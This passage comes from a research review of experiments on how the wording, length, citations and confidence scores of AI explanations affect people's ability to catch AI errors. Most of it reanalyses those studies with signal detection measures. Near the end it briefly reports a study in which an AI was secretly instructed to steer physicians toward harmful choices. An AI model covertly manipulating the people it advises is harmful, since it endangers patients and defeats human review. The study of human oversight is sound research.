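Park and colleagues write that confident framing makes people "less sensitive to flawed logic". In signal detection theory, that would be a fall in sensitivity. But the percentages for each tone can't establish such a fall, and the results by type of error show why.

| Reasoning | Flagged when verdict right | Flagged when verdict wrong | Average |
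|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.5% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 68.5% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 64.5% |

The average of all four rows is exactly 47.0%, the same as the rate for neutral wording. The average of the three flawed kinds alone is 57.5%, well above the rate for any tone. So the rates for each tone almost certainly include people who read error-free reasoning, for whom reporting an error was a false alarm. The fall from 47.0% to 40.5% may therefore reflect fewer false alarms as well as fewer errors caught.

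The next table shows possible explanations for the fall, calculated on the assumption that the rates by type of error apply to neutral wording and that a quarter of the participants shown each tone read error-free reasoning.

| | Flawed reasoning flagged | Error-free reasoning flagged | All flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 57.5% | 15.5% | 47.0% | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Confident wording, criterion shifts | 50.2% | 11.5% | 40.5% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
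| Confident wording, sensitivity falls | 48.8% | 15.5% | 40.5% | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Both explanations fit the published total and imply almost the same share of errors caught. They differ on how often people flagged error-free reasoning in a confident tone. About 67 people per tone read error-free reasoning, so the difference between 15.5% and 11.5% amounts to two or three people. The experiment was large for its main purpose, but a study would need about 1,100 people per tone reading error-free reasoning to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

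The results for different kinds of error give a little evidence about why confident wording might reduce error reports. If it only made people more reluctant to object, reports should fall by about 7 points for each kind of flawed reasoning. Park and colleagues found that reports fell for all three kinds, with the largest fall, 10 points, for omissions. This is roughly what a general reluctance would produce. People may also have become worse at noticing missing steps, but with about 67 people per tone for each kind of error, a 10-point fall is not distinguishable from a 7-point one.

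Omissions are also the errors people are most likely to disagree about. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention. When the researchers asked a language model the same general question about factual or logical errors, it flagged 31% of the omissions. After they gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it flagged 79%, with no increase in false alarms. Participants may therefore have noticed some of the missing steps but not counted them as errors, and confident wording could have made them more lenient.

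Whichever explanation is right, tone had a much smaller effect than the verdict. People flagged 59% of the reasoning that led to a wrong verdict and 35% of the reasoning that led to a right one. Most of this difference was a change in criterion. The criterion, c, was 0.93 with a right verdict and 0.05 with a wrong one, whereas tone could have shifted it by at most about 0.19. People seem to have searched for flaws, or at least reported them, mainly when they disliked the conclusion. This is partly reasonable, since a wrong verdict is some evidence of a mistake in the reasoning.

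Suppose reviewers like these handled 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 were flawed. If confident wording only shifted their criterion, they would miss about 7 more errors and raise 36 fewer false alarms. If it reduced their sensitivity, they would miss about 9 more errors without raising fewer false alarms.

### Persuasive and propagandistic wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) went beyond mild changes such as adding "clearly" to a sentence and tried to produce the strongest effects they could. They recruited 320 people online to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. All participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three groups also saw a justification, which the researchers had asked the model to write as an ordinary explanation, in a persuasive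 style, or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". A fourth group saw the prediction alone.

The extreme justifications were hard to mistake for neutral analysis. One described a 28-year-old executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Another ended by calling any doubt that a student would pass "a baseless attack".

Marusich and colleagues preregistered predictions that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more often, make their decisions less accurate, and make their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. The results supported none of these predictions. The researchers found no evidence that the type of justification substantially affected how well confidence matched accuracy, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but people followed the AI most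 often when it gave a neutral justification. The increase over a bare prediction was smaller with persuasive wording and smaller still with propaganda, and only the increase with the neutral justification was statistically significant.

That comparison shows the effect of having a justification at all, but it provides little evidence about tone. Results for the three wordings did not differ reliably. The apparent decline from neutral to extreme wording suggests that persuasion may backfire, but does not establish it.

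People can also change how they use advice without a measurable change in accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Suppose the AI is right about 70% of the time, as it was here, and a justification makes people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often. They gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones. The net gain of 2 points would be very hard to detect, even though people would be accepting more errors. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones, which would mean people had become worse at telling them apart.

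Two other exploratory results hint that persuasive wording did some harm. In the group that read neutral justifications, 25 of 80 people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 18 of 80 for persuasive wording and 19 of 80 for propaganda. These differences could easily be due to chance. People also took much longer to answer after reading propaganda. They may have been thinking harder, or they may still have been reading, since the text appeared word by word and timing began when the last word appeared.

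The manipulation changed more than tone. For the young executive, the neutral version described her 28-hour working week as less than full-time, but added that bonuses could make up the difference. The persuasive version presented the short week as a possible sign of a high hourly wage, and the extreme version called it "a strategic choice". The persuasive version also cited her race as a possible economic advantage, which the neutral version did not mention. A careful reader could accept one of these arguments and object to another. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulation did not vary persuasiveness alone.

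*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) varied the content even more. Ninety-eight people judged whether 40 claims were true, and could ask for advice before giving a final answer. The advice came in eight rhetorical patterns. The plain version stated the key evidence, while others explained it step by step, posed Socratic questions, left out the crucial fact or tried to mislead. Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Socratic questions did not raise it significantly, even though people spent 18 seconds longer on each claim with them than with the plain version.

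One pattern in this experiment comes close to a change in tone. To provoke distrust, the researchers surrounded correct information with absurdities, such as praise for the noble gases' "noble and mild nature in society". Accuracy still rose by 18 points, and final accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with the plain version. The silly wording apparently did little to reduce accuracy when the text still included the fact that settled the question.

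People most preferred the advice pattern that added tangential context, even though it produced no significant improvement and other patterns helped them more. Confidence rose after every kind of advice, including the kinds that did not make answers more accurate. A company that chose its assistant's style from satisfaction ratings could therefore choose one that helps users less. Sabouri and colleagues rightly present the study as exploratory. Each pattern appeared with only a fixed set of five claims, so a pattern could look good because its claims happened to suit it.

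### Hedges, politeness and warmth

Experiments on softer wording have produced both encouraging and confusing results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with false AI output, describes an early and influential test of hedging by Kim and colleagues (2024). They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine that expressed uncertainty either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

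First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it, and their answers became more accurate. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction that were not statistically significant. This contrast is limited evidence that an AI should say "I", because one effect can reach significance and another narrowly miss it without any reliable difference between the two. The rise in accuracy is more informative than the drop in agreement because it shows that people benefited from being more cautious. However, it does not show that they became better at identifying wrong answers, since people can also become more accurate by following an error-prone system less often.

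*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) used signal detection analysis, which can make that distinction. Participants took a difficult quiz with help from a polite or neutral chatbot that was sometimes wrong. According to a summary in the review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, people with the polite chatbot had modestly higher sensitivity to false answers and a more conservative response bias.

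This is close to the opposite of the fear that politeness makes people more likely to accept an AI's answers. A conservative bias normally means reluctance to report whatever one is looking for. If people were looking for false answers, those with the polite chatbot flagged fewer answers but did so more accurately. If the researchers instead counted accepting a correct answer as the hit, a conservative bias would mean that people were more reluctant to accept advice.

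Politeness in English often involves hedging, as in "you might want to consider", so a polite chatbot may sound less certain as well as more courteous. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes the experiment as a test of "polite or hedged language". Researchers would need to test politeness and hedging separately before concluding that courtesy itself makes people vigilant. The paper also presents the result as relevant to health information, although the participants were taking a quiz.

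In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was either warm or not. They agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. They also agreed more with it when it was right, but that increase was not statistically significant. Warmth did not predict whether people verified the chatbot's answers, and it did not significantly affect their accuracy.

Those results are consistent, because accepting more right answers can offset the losses from accepting more wrong ones, as in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. The paper interprets warmth as a subconscious nudge towards overreliance, partly because only seven participants mentioned it in their comments. This is weak evidence of an unconscious process, since people leave out many things they noticed. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, so the simplest interpretation is that warmth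 made people somewhat more agreeable in general. Showing that warmth interferes with telling right answers from wrong ones would require a reliably larger increase in agreement with the wrong ones.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They complain that most studies record only reliance and infer the other two. Tone could affect one of these without affecting the others. Park and colleagues asked about flaws in the reasoning and found an effect. Okoso and colleagues looked at changes in ratings of risk and found none. *The Decision to Verify* found a difference in agreement with wrong answers but not in checking.

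Park and colleagues' data contain the clearest example. Half of their flawed justifications led to a right verdict, so a participant who missed the flaw could still approve a sound recommendation. When the verdict was wrong, average agreement was about 2.5 out of 7 whatever the tone, so most people rejected it. Confident wording made participants less likely to report bad reasoning but no more likely to accept bad verdicts. That may be because most people have firm views about everyday morality and do not need an AI's reasoning to reach them. A reviewer deciding whether a drug dose is right might depend on the reasoning much more, and a missed flaw could then more easily lead to a wrong decision. The experiment doesn't settle this, and it would be wrong to cite it as proof that confident wording causes overreliance. Participants were also asked directly whether the reasoning contained an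 error. Reviewers at work are seldom asked this, so they may notice fewer flaws whatever the tone.

How easily a reviewer can check the AI depends on the task. A contradiction is visible in the text, and looking at the picture can expose a hallucinated detail, but noticing an omission takes more effort because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Confident wording seems to have had its largest effect on omissions, which fits the idea that tone matters more when checking is hard. But the same idea would also predict a large effect on ratings of reoffending, where checking is nearly impossible, and Okoso and colleagues found none. One possible explanation is that the AI's numerical score, such as "Recidivism Risk Score: 7", had already shown readers its assessment, so the wording added little. Park and colleagues' participants saw a verdict but no number, so the wording was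 their only indication of how certain the system was.

The experiments also differ in how strong the wording was, and stronger wording does not seem to have more influence. A few boosters changed how often people reported errors, while outright propaganda did not make people follow predictions more often than neutral explanations did. People can recognise an attempt to persuade them and resist it. One participant in the experiment on reoffending found the authoritative justifications "persuasive and logical", while another felt that "the extreme language undermined the accuracy". Okoso and colleagues' design also made the tone unusually conspicuous, because everyone read the neutral version first and then saw the same reasons in a different tone. If subtle wording works partly because people don't notice it, this design would underestimate its effect. No experiment here varied the strength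 of confident wording in small steps with the content fixed, so we don't know how strong the wording has to be before people start to resist it.

Feedback may explain more than any of these. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, as did Sabouri and colleagues. In the experiments on estimating body weight described earlier, such feedback removed the effect of an adviser's confidence. Someone who has just seen a propagandist get three students wrong can judge its reliability better from those errors than from its prose. Park and colleagues' participants saw one justification and got no feedback, so they could judge its tone only from what they already knew about people and machines that sound confident. Their situation is closer to that of a reviewer who rarely learns how cases turn out, but a reviewer also sees hundreds of justifications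 from the same system and may get used to its tone.

Marusich and colleagues showed each participant only one tone, as did Okoso and colleagues in their final round, and Park and colleagues assigned tone at random. In each case, tone could not help participants tell a good recommendation from a bad one. People may respond differently to a system whose tone varies with its accuracy.

An experimenter can make a chatbot warmer without changing its answers, but a company that trains a model for warmth may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after such training on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average, with a similar pattern across models of very different sizes.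 Such errors would give users a reason to check a warm assistant more carefully than a neutral one, but users in *The Decision to Verify* did not do so.

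## Experiments that change the length, reasons, sources and confidence scores shown

A model that writes in a more certain tone may also write longer justifications, give more reasons or cite more sources. Lay participants respond to all of these features, but benefit only when the features differ between right and wrong recommendations. For example, a reviewer can use a source that contradicts the AI, or a confidence score that falls when the AI is more likely to be wrong. An extra paragraph looks like evidence, but it doesn't help the reviewer judge a recommendation if it appears whether or not the AI is right.

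### Length compared with wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied wording and length in the same experiments, so the two effects can be compared directly. They asked 179 online participants to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Each participant saw 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions or to trivia questions. The text described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was either a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

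People gave higher ratings to answers with surer wording and to answers with longer explanations. The researchers tested both differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. The Bayes factor was above 100 for each step up in stated certainty in each of three experiments. For long versus short explanations, it reached 25 only when the researchers pooled the three experiments. Wording therefore had the larger effect, relative to how much participants varied.

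However, "I am not sure" is much blunter than a "may" mid-sentence, and the hedged explanations often contained extra reasons for doubt. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. The long hedged explanation suggested that the carts might then move in different directions, which is impossible, while the long confident one gave another argument for the answer. A reader could respond to those claims and ignore the hedge. The single-sentence versions avoid this problem because they differ only in stated certainty.

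Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences, where 0.5 is guessing (d′ was about 0.14 and 0.25). The Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference. However, the participants knew little about the exam subjects, and someone who knew more could get more out of a long explanation. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model.

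Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if wording matched the model's internal probability of being right. They selected only the responses where the two matched, and people separated right from wrong answers better in these than participants who had read the models' ordinary explanations. Some of this improvement comes from the selection itself, because people rate confidently worded answers higher and the model's internal probability is a fairly good guide to accuracy. No participant used a system whose tone they could learn to rely on.

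Participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate in the matching cases, because knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal a better one. A reviewer who can reject a recommendation or send it to a colleague could still benefit from knowing it is doubtful.

### Reasons added to a bare answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested reasons and sources together. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The table shows the share of Theta's answers that participants followed. The last two columns are calculated from those shares. As in earlier sections, they count rejecting a wrong answer as a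 hit.

| Shown with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

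Adding an explanation mainly shifted the criterion, making people less willing to reject any answer, right or wrong. Adding sources mainly raised sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and barely changed the criterion. This calculation is rough because it pools people with different habits, but Kim and colleagues' own analysis supports it. They found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

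The better design depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people made correct decisions in 47.7% of cases with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded the same way, they would have decided correctly in 72% of cases with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. They would still have caught 32% of the errors with sources but only 17% with explanations.

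Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, as one of several in which explanations made people more likely to rely on an AI even when it was wrong. This is consistent with Marusich and colleagues' finding that people relied more on an AI when it gave neutral justifications than when it gave only predictions.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a recent paper by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that explanations lead people to abandon correct judgments. In its experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. They then saw the opinion of an AI that was wrong half the time, and about half of them also saw how the car's features had influenced that opinion.

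The raw results are weaker than the claim. Participants dropped one correct answer each on average, and the correlation between seeing explanations and dropping correct answers was 0.105. That correlation amounts to about 0.3 more dropped answers per person, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.14).

Matschak and colleagues rely instead on a chain of associations. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, people who found it transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those opinions dropped more correct answers. But the researchers randomised only the explanations, and participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who had deferred to it a lot may have credited it with competence to justify doing so. The link with responsibility deserves more attention because Skitka found a stronger one in the flight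 simulator, but both experiments found only a correlation.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and participants opened one for about 26% of the answers that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for answers without links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

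The links in that experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, but irrelevant links can raise trust too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked and got answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones but, according to the researchers, people still trusted those answers more than answers with none. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers.

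Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found something similar with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. Links increased people's trust in AI search results and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones. Neither experiment measured whether people caught errors. Together with Kim and colleagues' results, though, they suggest that a link makes an answer look better supported even if nobody opens it, and that readers can use its contents to find out whether the answer is right.

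Real evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness (2023)*, people checked claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. Those with passages alone were more confident than those with an explanation alone, including when they were wrong.

Reviewers can notice a contradiction within a justification without clicking on anything. Of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues generated for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant that the answer was wrong. Participants still followed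 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance on only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of that gap.

Park and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, and they reported most of the contradictions. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study only had to give an answer. People may catch far more contradictions when asked to look for errors, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

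The absence of a contradiction is much less informative. Of Kim and colleagues' 21 consistent explanations, 12 supported right answers and 9 wrong ones, so consistency raised the chance that an answer was right from 50% to only 57%. If a model learned to write more consistently without becoming more accurate, reviewers would lose a useful clue to its errors.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score such as "85%" is more precise than "clearly", and a reviewer can compare it across cases. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two of their earlier experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Everyone in the reanalysis saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence score and either a local or a general explanation. Local explanations showed how the applicant's details had influenced the recommendation, while general ones described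 rules or the model's overall behaviour.

Cau and Spano found that, among cases where the AI was right, a high confidence score nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision. Their coefficients imply that people given general explanations decided correctly about 49% of the time when the score was low and 73% when it was high. For people given local explanations, the figures were about 59% and 81%.

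The score may not explain the whole difference, because high and low scores belonged to different applicants, and those with high scores may also have been easier to judge. Separating the effect of the score from that of the applicant would require showing the same applicant with different scores. This analysis also left out every wrong recommendation, so it can't show whether a high score leads people to accept errors.

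Cau and Spano examined need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, in cases where the AI gave wrong recommendations with low confidence scores. Among people with a low need for cognition, those shown local explanations copied the AI's error less often than those shown general ones (11% against 28%). Among people with a high need for cognition, those shown local explanations copied it more often (24% against 17%). Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people may engage more deeply with a detailed explanation and end up rationalising the AI's mistake.

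This reversal is only a lead for further research. It depends on 133 decisions across four groups, with a p-value of 0.041, and the paper is inconsistent about how it divided people by need for cognition. The published coefficients also imply much higher rates of copying for job applications, between 62% and 81%. All of these recommendations had low scores, so the reversal concerns the type of explanation and does not show that the two need-for-cognition groups respond differently to scores.

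Displaying certainty doesn't always raise trust. Li and Aral coloured an AI's text orange where its confidence was low. Some participants also saw green where its confidence was high. Both displays made people trust the text less, but no one saw green without orange, so the orange may have caused the drop in both cases.

A confidence score is useful to a reviewer only if it is well calibrated, and Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that few studies have compared how people respond to well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores. The experiments here also didn't vary the score and the wording around it independently, so it remains untested whether showing a score leaves the wording with little effect, as it may have done in Okoso and colleagues' experiment on reoffending.

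### Response speed

People also infer confidence from how quickly an answer arrives. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, then rate how confident the decision-maker seemed from 0 to 100. Participants rated faster decisions as more confident, and speed affected their ratings slightly more for the robot than for the person. The program drew response times at random from a range that suited the difficulty of the image and whether the choice was correct, so neither is likely to explain the effect of speed.

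Participants also thought the robot was more confident than the person (54 against 46), although the researchers had given both the same performance. In a further experiment, 52 participants changed their answers more often on an algorithm's advice than on another person's. Colombatto and Fleming did not test whether faster advice was more persuasive, so the evidence that speed affects reliance is indirect.

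It is reasonable to infer certainty from a person's quick answer, since people usually answer faster when they are sure. But a language model's delay may depend on how much text it writes or how busy the servers are. A reviewer who judges a model the same way could mistake a fast response caused by light network traffic for a sign of certainty.

### Consequences for studies of tone

If an experimenter asks a model to "rewrite this more confidently" and the new text is 60 words longer, they can't attribute the result to tone. The difference in length could bias the result in either direction. If the hedged version is longer, its length should make people more confident, which would partly hide the effect of the hedging. But if the extra words give reasons for doubt, those reasons could make hedging look more powerful than it is. Where text appears word by word, a longer justification also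 takes longer to finish, which might make it seem less confident.

Matching word counts removes only the first of these problems, since two 80-word texts can contain different numbers of reasons. Park and colleagues changed only the certainty words, which largely avoids all of these problems, so their result is better evidence about tone than the results for persuasive text.

Experiments that varied tone and another feature independently, as Steyvers and colleagues did with length, would show whether the two interact. Testing tone with sources would be especially useful because researchers can count how often people open a source to check the AI's justification. If confident wording led people to open fewer links, it could weaken review even among people who say they trust the AI no more than before.

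## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments described so far knew little about the subjects they were judging. Professionals may have less need to judge an AI by how sure it sounds, because they can check its justification themselves, as a radiologist can by looking at the scan. They may also respond more strongly to some kinds of message because of professional habits such as following protocols. Few researchers have given the same AI advice to both professionals and lay people, and hardly any have changed only its wording.

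### Instructions and risk flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison, with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts recruited. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies, and for each chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

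Some participants decided alone. The rest had advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat the groups alike. Some of the participants with advice received it worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others received it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the instruction group read a recommendation to send it, while the flag group saw no flag.

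The table shows how much the model's advice to call the police raised the odds that participants did so, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |

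An odds ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference. If someone would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, a ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%, 3.82 raises it to about 62%, and 0.87 lowers it to about 27%.

Clinicians followed the biased model's instructions somewhat less than non-experts did, but chance could easily produce that difference (p is about 0.3, based on the published intervals). In both groups, the biased model's instructions had more influence than its flags, and the gap is far too large to be chance (p < 0.001). Clinical training therefore did not remove the effect of the instructions, whatever its cause.

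That influence may not have come from tone, because the two forms also differ in content. A flag reports a risk and leaves the reader to decide whether it justifies calling the police, while an instruction includes that decision. Someone could accept everything in the flag and still send medical help. The instruction also isn't especially commanding, since "our model thinks you should" is milder than "call the police". The experiment therefore suggests that recommending an action has more influence than reporting a reason for it, but it doesn't show whether a firmly worded recommendation has more influence than a tentative one.

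Adam and colleagues were mainly interested in unequal treatment. Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased model gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When it gave flags instead, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed reliably from 1. But the drop from 1.54 to 1.12 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25), while the drop from 1.49 to 0.79 probably isn't (p ≈ 0.03). The evidence that flags made clinicians stop following the biased model is stronger than the evidence that flags removed racial bias.

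Reducing the influence of advice is a disadvantage when the advice is good. Non-experts took little notice of flags from either model. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended the police too often for clinicians to find it reasonable. This pattern is consistent with good oversight, but it doesn't establish that clinicians were better at spotting bad advice. The difference between the two flag results for clinicians is borderline (p is about 0.05), and the published results compare participants' choices with the model's advice rather than with a correct answer. Whether a man in crisis will turn violent is also only partly a medical question, so this was not a strong test of clinical expertise.

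### How far expertise protects reviewers

Expertise should help more when the question falls within a professional's own field. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden. Participants decided whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected, then saw the same photographs in a new order with diagnostic probabilities supposedly from an AI. One of the researchers had invented the probabilities, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

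| Clinical experience | Accuracy when AI right: alone → with AI | Accuracy when AI wrong: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced physicians were misled more often, but the most experienced group's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, as much as any other group's. That group still gave the most correct answers despite the wrong advice, but it had also been the most accurate beforehand. Most of its advantage seems to have come from knowing more about eardrums rather than from greater resistance to the AI.

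The paper's own measure of automation bias leads to a similar conclusion. It divides the number of correct answers that participants abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept. The ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced physicians, who kept about 53% of their correct answers, and 1.2 for the least experienced, who kept about 45%. These percentages come from only about 57 and 94 decisions, so the difference could be due to chance.

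Even when a participant's first answer and the AI's were both right, the participant switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time (284 of 3,132 cases). People don't always give the same answer when they see the same photograph twice, so counting every right answer they abandoned after wrong advice somewhat overstates the advice's influence.

More experienced radiologists had a clearer advantage in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez (2026) discusses in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was about 20% for the inexperienced, 25% for the moderately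 experienced and 46% for the very experienced.

The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as the inexperienced ones, but they still missed more than half. A hospital can't use overall accuracy to identify the reviewers most likely to miss such errors, because the groups had similar results when the AI was right. If an AI were right 95% of the time, the least experienced group would be right in about 77% of cases and the most experienced in about 80%. These results don't show how each group would have read the same mammograms without the AI, so part of the difference between them may again be due to knowledge.

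In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines descriptions of behaviour in a child's medical record, labels them with diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees made no correct decisions, while clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time.

However, judging from the published percentages, these results come from only ten decisions, about two children. Trainees made four of the decisions and got none right, and trained clinicians made six and got four right. An exact test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.08. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction (p = 0.031), but their test also includes decisions where the software was right. On those, trainees did better than trained clinicians (69% against 56%), perhaps because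 they followed the software more readily. The pattern is plausible, but one or two different decisions would change it considerably.

Other experiments found no such advantage. Adam and colleagues cite research, apparently by Gaube and colleagues (2021), in which experts thought less of AI advice than non-experts did but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports that the behaviour of 28 breast cancer clinicians did not depend on their experience, although an experiment of that size could miss a fairly large difference. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found that experience did not clearly protect 225 physicians from an AI secretly instructed to steer them towards harmful choices.

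Expressing a low opinion of AI advice doesn't seem to be much of a safeguard, and professionals' opinions of it vary. AuntMinnie's trade report *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians both rated advice from an AI more highly than advice from a human expert.

In *'Just Like I Thought'*, Selten and colleagues (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive judgment, and explanations had no measurable effect on their trust. An officer who follows only advice that matches their intuition will resist many bad recommendations, but will also reject good ones that would have corrected a mistake. Such an officer will also accept biased recommendations when they share the AI's prejudice.

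Training in AI literacy is not enough to make a reviewer reliable. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial, apparently by Qazi and colleagues, in which faulty advice from a language model misled physicians who had received such training. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial doesn't show whether they would have made more errors without it.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

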